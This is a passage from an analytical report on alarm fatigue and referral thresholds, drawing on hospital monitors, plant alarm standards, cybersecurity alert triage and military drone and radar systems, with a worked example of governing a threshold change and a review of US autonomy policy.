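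Individual limits do not always reduce the number of alarms. In *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2021) simulated several methods on data from 39 surgical patients who had 18 complications in total.

| Method | Complications detected | Alarms per patient per day |
|---|---|---|
| Standard limits, 14-minute delay | 11 of 18 | 0.49 |
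| Individual limits, based on the patient's first day | 14 of 18 | 1.81 |
| Standard limits, 24-minute delay | 9 of 18 | 0.25 |
| Lower minimum limits at night | 11 of 18 | 0.45 |
| Higher maximum limits by day and soon after surgery, 24-minute delay | 13 of 18 | 0.59 |

Individual limits detected three more complications but nearly quadrupled the alarms. The night-time limits removed a few alarms without losing any complications, probably because they relied on the already known slowing of heart rate and breathing during sleep. The last row is odd because each of its three changes detected fewer complications when used alone. Van Rossum and colleagues chose the settings using the same 18 complications, so this improvement may not recur in other patients.

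A referral system could similarly learn what is normal at each location. A threshold that suits farmland would produce constant false referrals in a scrapyard, which is full of strange shapes. But whatever is present while the system is learning becomes part of the baseline. A launcher already hidden in the scrapyard would look normal, just as a patient's vital signs would if the patient was already deteriorating on the first day. If the baseline keeps updating, an enemy could change the scene gradually enough to avoid a referral.

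### Confirmation by a second sensor

Suppose two sensors, such as a camera and a radar, observe each object in the 40-platform example, and each sensor has a d′ of 3. At a threshold of 2.33, each flags 1% of harmless objects and 75% of threats. If their errors are independent, both flag 0.01% of harmless objects (1% × 1%) and 56% of threats (75% × 75%).

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false referrals from 200 an hour to 2, but it also cuts the share of threats referred from 75% to 56%. That is still far more than the 24% that one sensor would refer if its threshold were raised enough to produce only 2 false referrals an hour. The unit can also lower both thresholds to catch more threats, while accepting some increase in false referrals.

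| False referrals an hour | Threats referred: one sensor | Both sensors must agree | Scores added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 46% | 76% | 88% |
| 2 | 24% | 56% | 70% |

Adding the radar and photograph scores works better than requiring both sensors to agree, because a very suspicious radar return can make up for an unremarkable photograph. If both must agree, an enemy can avoid an alert by fooling only one. The system will also miss threats that only one sensor can detect unless it treats a missing view as unknown rather than as a sign of safety.

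Shared errors quickly reduce these gains. Suppose the radar flags 10% of the harmless objects that the camera wrongly flags, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. False referrals then rise from 2 an hour to 20. If the radar flags half of those objects, they rise to 100 an hour. Two cameras in the same fog will share errors, and so may two models trained on the same data. Even quite different sensors may both flag a harmless vehicle that really is unusual.

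Hospital data show that checking alarms against a second signal can reduce false alarms when that signal measures something different. Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues (2008), in *Reducing false alarm rates for critical arrhythmias using the arterial blood pressure waveform*, checked 5,386 heart-rhythm alarms against arterial blood pressure. Their software removed 60% of the false alarms. It lost no true alarms in four of the five categories, but removed 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. The heart can still produce a pulse during that rhythm, so a normal-looking pressure trace is weaker evidence that the alarm is false.

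### Grouping repeated alerts

A drone that circles a tractor may refer it to the operator four times. If every harmless object in the example were referred four times, grouping the referrals by object would turn 200 referrals an hour into 50 cases. To do this, the system has to match images of the same object, usually by position, movement and appearance. A wrong match can attach a new threat to a case the operator has already dismissed, for example if a launcher parks where the tractor had been.

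Cloud-computing companies face a similar problem when one fault sets off thousands of alerts. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on alerts from four online services. One method kept a single alert from each cluster of similar ones, and another suppressed any alert that resembled one from the previous minute. Both removed about 90% of the alerts but discarded some that engineers needed to diagnose real failures.

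Grouping alerts into cases is safer if the system keeps every alert available inside its case and reopens the case when something changes. A new location, a sharply higher score or a different sensor should count as a change.

### Alarms that show likelihood

A likelihood alarm keeps the extra referrals but shows the operator which are more likely to be real. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988), people did a tracking task while checking a set of numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitor used colours or spoken words to show how likely a signal was. These alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found that people trusted likelihood alarms more than simple on-off ones, complied with them more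 and performed better on both tasks.

In the 40-platform example, the system could mark referrals above 3.09 as urgent and those between 2.33 and 3.09 as routine. Each hour it would produce about 22 urgent referrals, 8.5% of them real, and about 181 routine ones, 0.6% of them real. A busy operator could open the urgent cases first and still catch most of the referred threats.

Operators may never get to the routine cases. The unit would then check only 46% of all threats, the same as if it had raised the threshold to 3.09, but the unopened cases would leave a record. The labels can also become wrong. If threats became ten times rarer, only about 0.9% of urgent referrals would be real threats, and operators might stop believing the label.

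### What happened when hospitals reduced their alarms

Boston Medical Center ran the best-known trial, on a 24-bed cardiac unit. According to Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue*, alarms fell from 88,000 to 10,000 a week. Linson's *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (2014) describes a six-week test in which the hospital upgraded some warning alarms to crisis alarms and nurses adjusted the settings to each patient. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* identifies the upgraded alarms as those for slow and fast heartbeats and for heart-rate limits.

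Turning warnings into crisis alarms helped reduce the number of alarms because it gave nurses a reason to correct unsuitable limits. The old warnings could stop by themselves and then sound again, so nurses could leave them unanswered. A crisis alarm required someone to look at it and act. The hospital also widened the default heart-rate limits.

Whalen and colleagues (2014), in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, reported no harm from missed cardiac events and a 50% fall in emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped. But the study compared one 24-bed unit before and after the change, with no control group, and such emergencies are rare on a unit that size. Even if ten dangerous episodes had occurred and none had been missed, the true miss rate could plausibly have been as high as 26%. When the hospital extended the changes to all its medical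 and surgical units, alarms fell by a smaller proportion, from 1 million a week to 400,000.

Analyses of larger datasets often measure only the number of alarms. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes a retrospective analysis of more than 150,000 hours of monitoring on general wards. An oxygen limit of 80% produced 88% fewer alarms than a limit of 88%, and adding a 15-second delay removed 71% of the rest, for a total reduction of over 96%. However, the earlier randomised trial found more low-oxygen episodes after a much smaller change in the limit.

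Hospitals can also try to improve responses directly. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses reminded of good alarm practice responded 15% to 23% faster. This is useful evidence about alarm fatigue, but it does not show how many emergencies a monitor missed.

### Machine learning and risk-based triage

Some newer systems sort alerts after detectors produce them. Yu and colleagues' AlertGuardian learns which alerts keep appearing whether or not anything is wrong, and filters them out. It removed 94% to 95.5% of alerts across the four services, compared with about 85% for a severity-based filter.

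On one gaming platform, AlertGuardian cut daily alerts from 300,000 to 15,000, with an F1 score of 0.92 for critical alerts. F1 combines the share of critical alerts that the filter keeps with the share of kept alerts that are critical. With a score of 0.92, the filter could have dropped as many as 15% of the critical alerts. Yu and colleagues identified critical alerts from engineers' incident reports, so failures that nobody reported would not count as misses.

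AlertGuardian also suggests changes to the rules that produce alerts. Engineers accepted 81% of its proposals to remove duplicate rules, but only 25% of those to adjust thresholds and 11% of those based on time of day. They seem to have been much more willing to remove a duplicate rule than to accept a new trade-off between false alarms and misses.

A simpler method, risk-based alerting, ranks alerts by what else has happened on the same computer or network address. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of it, on eight datasets, in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). They scored each alert on its severity, the number and variety of nearby alerts, how rare its type was and whether it recurred at regular intervals. On datasets not used to set its weights, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity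 alone.

In the dataset with the rarest attacks, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. An analyst who reviewed the top 10% would have seen 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts had been ranked by severity, but about 95% of the alerts in that top 10% were false. The most useful single measure was the number of different detection rules that had fired on the same machine within an hour. The military equivalent might be an odd vehicle, an unfamiliar radio signal and a new radar track in the same place.

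Much of this performance depended on seeing later alerts. The best version used alerts from before and after the one it was scoring, so its one-hour measure required a 30-minute wait. When it could use only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75. That is barely better than ranking by severity, though Uetz and colleagues consider the loss manageable. The loss varied widely across datasets, and the score was still 0.97 in the one with the rarest attacks. An analyst looking for hidden launchers might be able to wait half an hour, but an air-defence crew could not.

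Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, and the researchers did not test whether analysts became less fatigued. An attacker who knew the method could also spread out the steps of an attack so that they did not fall within the same hour.

Medical triage systems use similar ideas. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes software that flagged a treatment decision if it was unusual for patients in a similar condition and still looked unusual a day later. Experts judged between 25% and 66% of its alerts to be useful, depending on the type of decision and how unusual it was. This measures the predictive value of the alerts, but not how many errors the software missed. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* describes a more recent German project that has been developing AI to suggest alarm limits for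 each patient, based on their records and earlier alarms.

### Holding the false-positive rate steady

A unit may want to choose a false-positive rate and have the software find the matching threshold. Conformal anomaly detection does this without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The unit first collects the scores of n inputs that it knows to be harmless. For each new input, the software then calculates

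p = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and refers the input if p is no greater than the chosen rate. With 999 harmless scores and a rate of 1%, it refers an input if no more than nine of the harmless scores are as high.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that a new harmless input is as likely as any input in the sample to have the highest score, the second highest and so on. If that holds, the chance of a false referral is at most 1%, however poor the detector is.

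Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that this basic guarantee is an average over all the samples a unit might have collected. With one sample of 999, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.7%, or about 100 to 340 false referrals an hour in the example. A larger sample narrows the range.

The method does not guarantee any hit rate, and most referrals will still be false when threats are rare.

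When harmless inputs change, as in the earlier example of new terrain, the guarantee fails until the unit collects a new sample. Automatic recalibration can restore the chosen rate by raising the threshold, but the system may then refer fewer threats without anyone deciding to accept that loss. A rule that always keeps the queue the same length can therefore cause threshold drift automatically.

If a system recalibrates its threshold so that it always refers 1% of inputs, an opponent can use decoys to make it miss more threats. For example, displaying 200 harmless decoys an hour with scores similar to those of threats would raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 2.67 and reduce the share of real threats referred from 75% to 63%.

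The enemy can instead make real threats look more ordinary. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only harmless inputs, but it is much less useful. If camouflage halves d′ to 1.5, the system still makes 200 false referrals an hour but refers only 20% of threats.

### Does an AI filter just hide the threshold?

One objection to all automatic triage is that placing an AI filter before the operator only moves the unseen threshold one step earlier, because the filter needs its own cut-off and the operator never sees the alerts below it. AlertGuardian, for example, has an adjustable cut-off, and a stricter setting removes more noise but loses more critical alerts.

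A filter can still improve detection if it uses new information, although the objection is correct about where misses can occur. Suppose a second model checks each referral in the example using earlier images of the same place, and passes 90% of threats and 10% of harmless objects. The operator then receives about 20 false referrals an hour and 67% of all threats. Raising the original threshold to get the same number of false referrals would leave only 46% of threats. If the second model used only the first model's score, it would do no better than the higher threshold.

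A filter trained on operators' past decisions could learn to repeat their mistakes. If tired operators dismissed half of the real threats they received, half of the threats in the training data would be labeled "harmless", and the filter could then remove similar threats before a rested operator could see them. The training data should instead include seeded threats and independently confirmed cases.

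The unit can also use the model to order the queue without deleting anything. Uetz and colleagues suggest showing the risk score as an extra column, so analysts can sort by either risk or time. Operators who run out of time will still miss threats near the bottom, but they can look further down on a quiet night, and a reviewer can sample the cases they never opened.

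## Controlling who may change a threshold, and for how long

With better filters, someone still has to decide which inputs an operator sees. Refineries and chemical plants have managed a similar decision for decades, because their staff can change or silence thousands of alarms from a keyboard.

### Alarm management in process plants

On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997). In 1999, EEMUA, a users' association, published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, which is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

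The main American standard is ISA-18.2, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). One catalogue lists the 2016 edition as the most current, but the American National Standards Institute's store marks it as historical, so a plant should check for a successor. The international counterpart is IEC 62682, whose latest edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

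Under ISA-18.2, an alarm should signal a problem that needs a timely response from the operator. Staff review each alarm and record its likely cause, what happens if nobody acts, and what the operator should do. If the operator has nothing to do, the condition should not trigger an alarm. This rule would have removed most of the nonactionable alarms in the hospital studies.

An operator can temporarily suppress, or "shelve", a nuisance alarm. The control system lists the shelved alarms and restores each one when its time runs out. A permanent change to an alarm limit needs a recorded reason, a review and an authorised approver. Auditors later check whether people follow these procedures and whether the limits in the control system still match the approved ones.

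A military unit could write similar entries for its referrals. In an entry for vehicles under netting, the unit might direct the operator to compare the image with yesterday's and with the radar data. Such entries work less well for unfamiliar objects, because nobody can list the causes of those referrals in advance.

Plants also set targets for how many alarms each operator receives. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives a typical target of fewer than 12 an hour on average and says action is needed above 18. No more than 10 should arrive in any ten minutes. In the 40-platform example, two operators share 203 referrals an hour, so each gets more than eight times the hourly target.

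The target should not be applied directly here, because a plant alarm may take many minutes to diagnose and fix, while 12 referrals take six minutes to check. Applying it could also do harm, because the two operators would meet it if the unit raised the threshold to about 3.06, but the system would then refer only 48% of threats. A unit that sets a workload limit therefore also needs a limit on missed threats.

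Many plants have struggled to meet the targets. Izadi, Shah and colleagues (2009), in *An Introduction to Alarm Analysis and Design*, reproduced a comparison in which the average was about 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation, against an EEMUA benchmark of 144. These figures are old, but the Energy Institute also warned in *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) that following EEMUA 191 could mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten. It said organisations found this hard to do while keeping operators aware of what the plant was doing.

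Ships have a related problem with too many alarms. LR (2024), a study by the classification society Lloyd's Register, used crew interviews and logged alarm data, and attributed much of the problem to many separate alarm requirements that nobody had considered together. As in threshold drift, many sensible decisions added up to a bad result, but here they produced too many alarms.

### One request, from crew to expiry

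The following example is constructed, and all its details are invented.

A radar at a coastal base refers suspicious tracks to one operator, who takes about 45 seconds to check each with a camera. The threshold for referral is 2.5 standard deviations above the average score for harmless tracks, and the system normally refers about 15 tracks an hour. In October, geese start crossing a marsh north of the base for two hours at dawn and two at dusk. Referrals rise to 105 an hour during these crossings, and the operator can check at most 80 of them.

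At dawn on the first day, the crew leader uses an emergency power to raise the threshold over the marsh for one hour. The crew then ask headquarters to raise it to 3.2 everywhere, until further notice.

An analyst replays 200 recorded drone flights over the marsh at several settings. The table is based on the assumption that the operator opens referrals at random when there are too many to open them all, and recognises every drone they check.

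| Setting | Drones referred in replay | Referrals an hour when geese are flying | Checking time needed per hour | Drones caught over the marsh when geese are flying | Drones caught at other times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 everywhere (current) | 184 of 200 | 105 | 79 min | 70% | 92% |
| 3.2 everywhere (crew's request) | 152 of 200 | 20 | 15 min | 76% | 76% |
| 2.9 over the marsh at dawn and dusk, 2.5 otherwise | 168 of 200 at 2.9 | 54 | 40 min | 84% | 92% |

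The crew are right that the current setting is failing. Their requested change would improve detection while the geese are flying but make it much worse for the other 20 hours of the day. The narrower change catches more drones than theirs at every hour, and the base commander approves it.

| Entry | What the record states |
|---|---|
| Reason | Geese cause up to 105 referrals an hour, and the operator can check 80 |
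| Change | Threshold rises from 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Area and hours | Marsh sector only, 6:30–8:30 am and 5–7 pm |
| Expected extra misses | The system fails to refer 16 in every 100 drones there, up from 8 |
| Approver | The base commander, who does not work on the queue and answers for attacks that get through |
| Compensating check | An extra lookout watches the marsh with a thermal camera, and an analyst reviews tracks that scored between 2.5 and 2.9 the same day |
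| Expiry | The software restores 2.5 after seven days |
| Test for renewal | The system and crew together catch at least 78 of 100 seeded drone tracks in the affected area and hours |

The number of extra misses is an estimate from only 200 recorded flights, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 13 in every 100. The record gives the figure for the affected hours because an enemy who knows about the geese will attack at dawn. A whole-day average would understate the danger, since the increase would be only about 1.3 in every 100 drones over the marsh if they came evenly around the clock.

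The record also shows the increase from the setting the commander originally approved, rather than from last week's setting, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

The compensating check needs an extra person, because having the same operator watch the thermal camera too would just move the overload to another screen. The analyst's review comes too late to stop a drone, but it may reveal a miss that nobody would otherwise discover.

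The seeded tracks go into the radar data, so the test covers both the threshold and the operator. If the true catch rate is 84%, as predicted, the base has about a 96% chance of passing. If the rate is still 70%, as it was before the change, the base's chance of passing is about 5%. Spread over 28 hours of goose flights, 100 seeded tracks come to fewer than four an hour.

If the base fails the test, the threshold goes back to 2.5 while the geese are still there. The commander then has to find a second operator or a better way of recognising flocks. If no spare staff or equipment were available, the change would probably be renewed when it expired, whatever the test showed.

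### Local or central control

The crew in the example knew about the geese before anyone else, and they needed relief within minutes. A distant headquarters might have taken days to reply and then refused out of caution. But crews rarely learn of a miss, so they are badly placed to judge how many more misses a looser threshold causes. It is understandable, then, that this crew asked for 3.2 everywhere.

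A headquarters can replay recorded threats and compare reports from many units. It may have learned, for example, that elsewhere an enemy is flying drones among birds.

However, central approval is not enough by itself. In the Guam case, a regional office and a technical centre had reportedly agreed to the temporary settings that suppressed low-altitude warnings, even though their staff did not have to listen to the nuisance alarms. An expiry date would have forced someone to review the settings.

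Mistakes made centrally also spread further, as they did when SigmaHQ's maintainers excluded whole program folders. If all units share one threshold, an enemy who finds a way past it at one unit can get past it at all of them.

Crews who cannot get a quick answer may also find relief that leaves no record, such as turning down the sound. I therefore think crews should be able to raise the threshold in an emergency, within limits on the size of the change, the area and the time. Headquarters should get immediate notice of each change and decide on anything longer or wider. Crews should not be able to raise the threshold for certain referrals, such as possible missiles. Massachusetts General Hospital similarly removed the option to turn off alarms for abnormal heart rhythms.

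Automatic expiry has two weaknesses. Successive shifts could keep re-entering a one-hour change until it was permanent in practice, so a third use in a week should trigger a review by headquarters. The threshold could also drop back during an attack and flood the operator with referrals. A ten-minute warning and one short extension would reduce that risk, as would a display that always shows the current setting and the time left. The experience of Patriot crews in 2003 showed how dangerous it can be to lose track of a system's mode.

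Lowering the threshold needs less control, because it does not make the system refer fewer threats. It should still be recorded, and its effect on workload checked, because it produces more false referrals.

### Workload, feedback and training

This procedure depends on crews admitting that they cannot keep up, which they may not do if commanders treat overload as poor performance. The confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the US Federal Aviation Administration is a useful model. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A military unit could similarly keep overload reports out of performance reviews, while still disciplining anyone who secretly changed a setting.

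Shift length matters too. Soldiers in a theatre of war typically operate Patriot for 12 to 24 hours at a time (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*). The Army shortened the night shift at Tower 22 after the attack there, but no published evidence shows whether this improved detection.

Shortening shifts to reduce tiredness also increases each operator's hourly workload unless the unit adds staff. Suppose six operators cover the 40 platforms in the example around the clock. On twelve-hour shifts, three are on duty at once, and each spends about 34 minutes of every hour checking referrals. On eight-hour shifts, only two are on duty, and each spends 51 minutes.

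Crews also need to learn how their referrals turned out. Reviewing each discovered miss with the crew would be better than giving them a weekly summary of totals, which would only show that nearly everything is harmless. The review would show whether the system failed to refer the threat or an operator dismissed it. Results from seeded tests would add enough cases to show which kinds of threat operators find difficult.

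Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, averaging 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias, which means accepting the system's recommendation without thinking critically, averaged only 3.0. Most soldiers said their training had stressed the dangers of this bias in firing decisions so heavily that they would not simply defer to the system.

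That confidence may be partly misplaced. The most experienced soldiers warned that operators could rely too much on the system in other ways, and linked this to attention fading during long periods at the controls. Interviews also cannot show what a crew would do under attack.

The soldiers' main concern, which applies directly to thresholds, was that a soldier might know which settings to adjust after receiving a message but not how the adjustment affects the system. They also said that operators who turned off or ignored alerts might not understand which mode the system was in. A commander could easily mistake this confusion for alarm fatigue, but better instruction would help more than fewer alerts.

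Drzymala and colleagues recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, instead of adding more drills on procedure. They wanted evaluators to measure the skills behind good supervision as well as outcomes such as whether the crew destroyed a missile. For a referral system, crews could practice by choosing a threshold, replaying recorded threats through it and seeing which ones the system fails to refer. This would give them some experience of misses, which they rarely get in daily work.

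Staying alert is harder to teach. Drzymala and colleagues note that soldiers rarely monitor a system for long periods until they deploy, so a short, busy exercise cannot prepare them for a quiet night.

### What US policy requires

DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out possible targets to an operator, but excludes unarmed platforms. The same referral software could therefore be covered on an armed drone but not on an unarmed surveillance drone.

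Several of its rules apply after a weapon enters service. After initial operational testing, further changes must go through the checks and tests that the Pentagon's testing director requires, to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The military service that owns the system must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Commanders must use the system in ways consistent with its design, testing and training, and the services must certify that operators have been trained.

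The directive does not mention referral thresholds. Raising a threshold might count as a "further change" that needs testing, particularly if operators rely on referrals to avoid attacking the wrong target. It might also count as an ordinary adjustment within limits that testers have already approved. The directive doesn't specify which, or whether a crew may make such a change. The answer for a particular weapon may be in its test plan, operating manual or a commander's orders, many of which are not public.

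The directive also differs in its main concern, which is preventing unintended attacks. When a referral system misses a threat, US forces may not attack at all. Still, the directive's definition of failure includes the effects of decoys and spoofing, so missed threats are not entirely outside its scope.

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, followed by annual reviews. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, including methods for maintaining high-security systems. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, so anyone applying the 2023 text should check whether a new version has replaced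 it.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid update if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the directive to cover software that can select targets and direct weapons against them without an operator. That could bring some targeting software under the directive's testing rules, but they might still not cover a system that only refers images to a person.

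Other recent policies aim to get systems into use faster. The Pentagon's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A November memo sought to reform the slow approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster fielding would give units useful equipment sooner, but they would probably have to do more of the tuning themselves, in places where the equipment was never tested.

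Written rules also don't guarantee compliance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said the Pentagon's AI projects did not always closely follow its own guidelines. A rule on thresholds would need the same checks as the thresholds themselves, starting with regularly comparing the settings in use with the approved settings.
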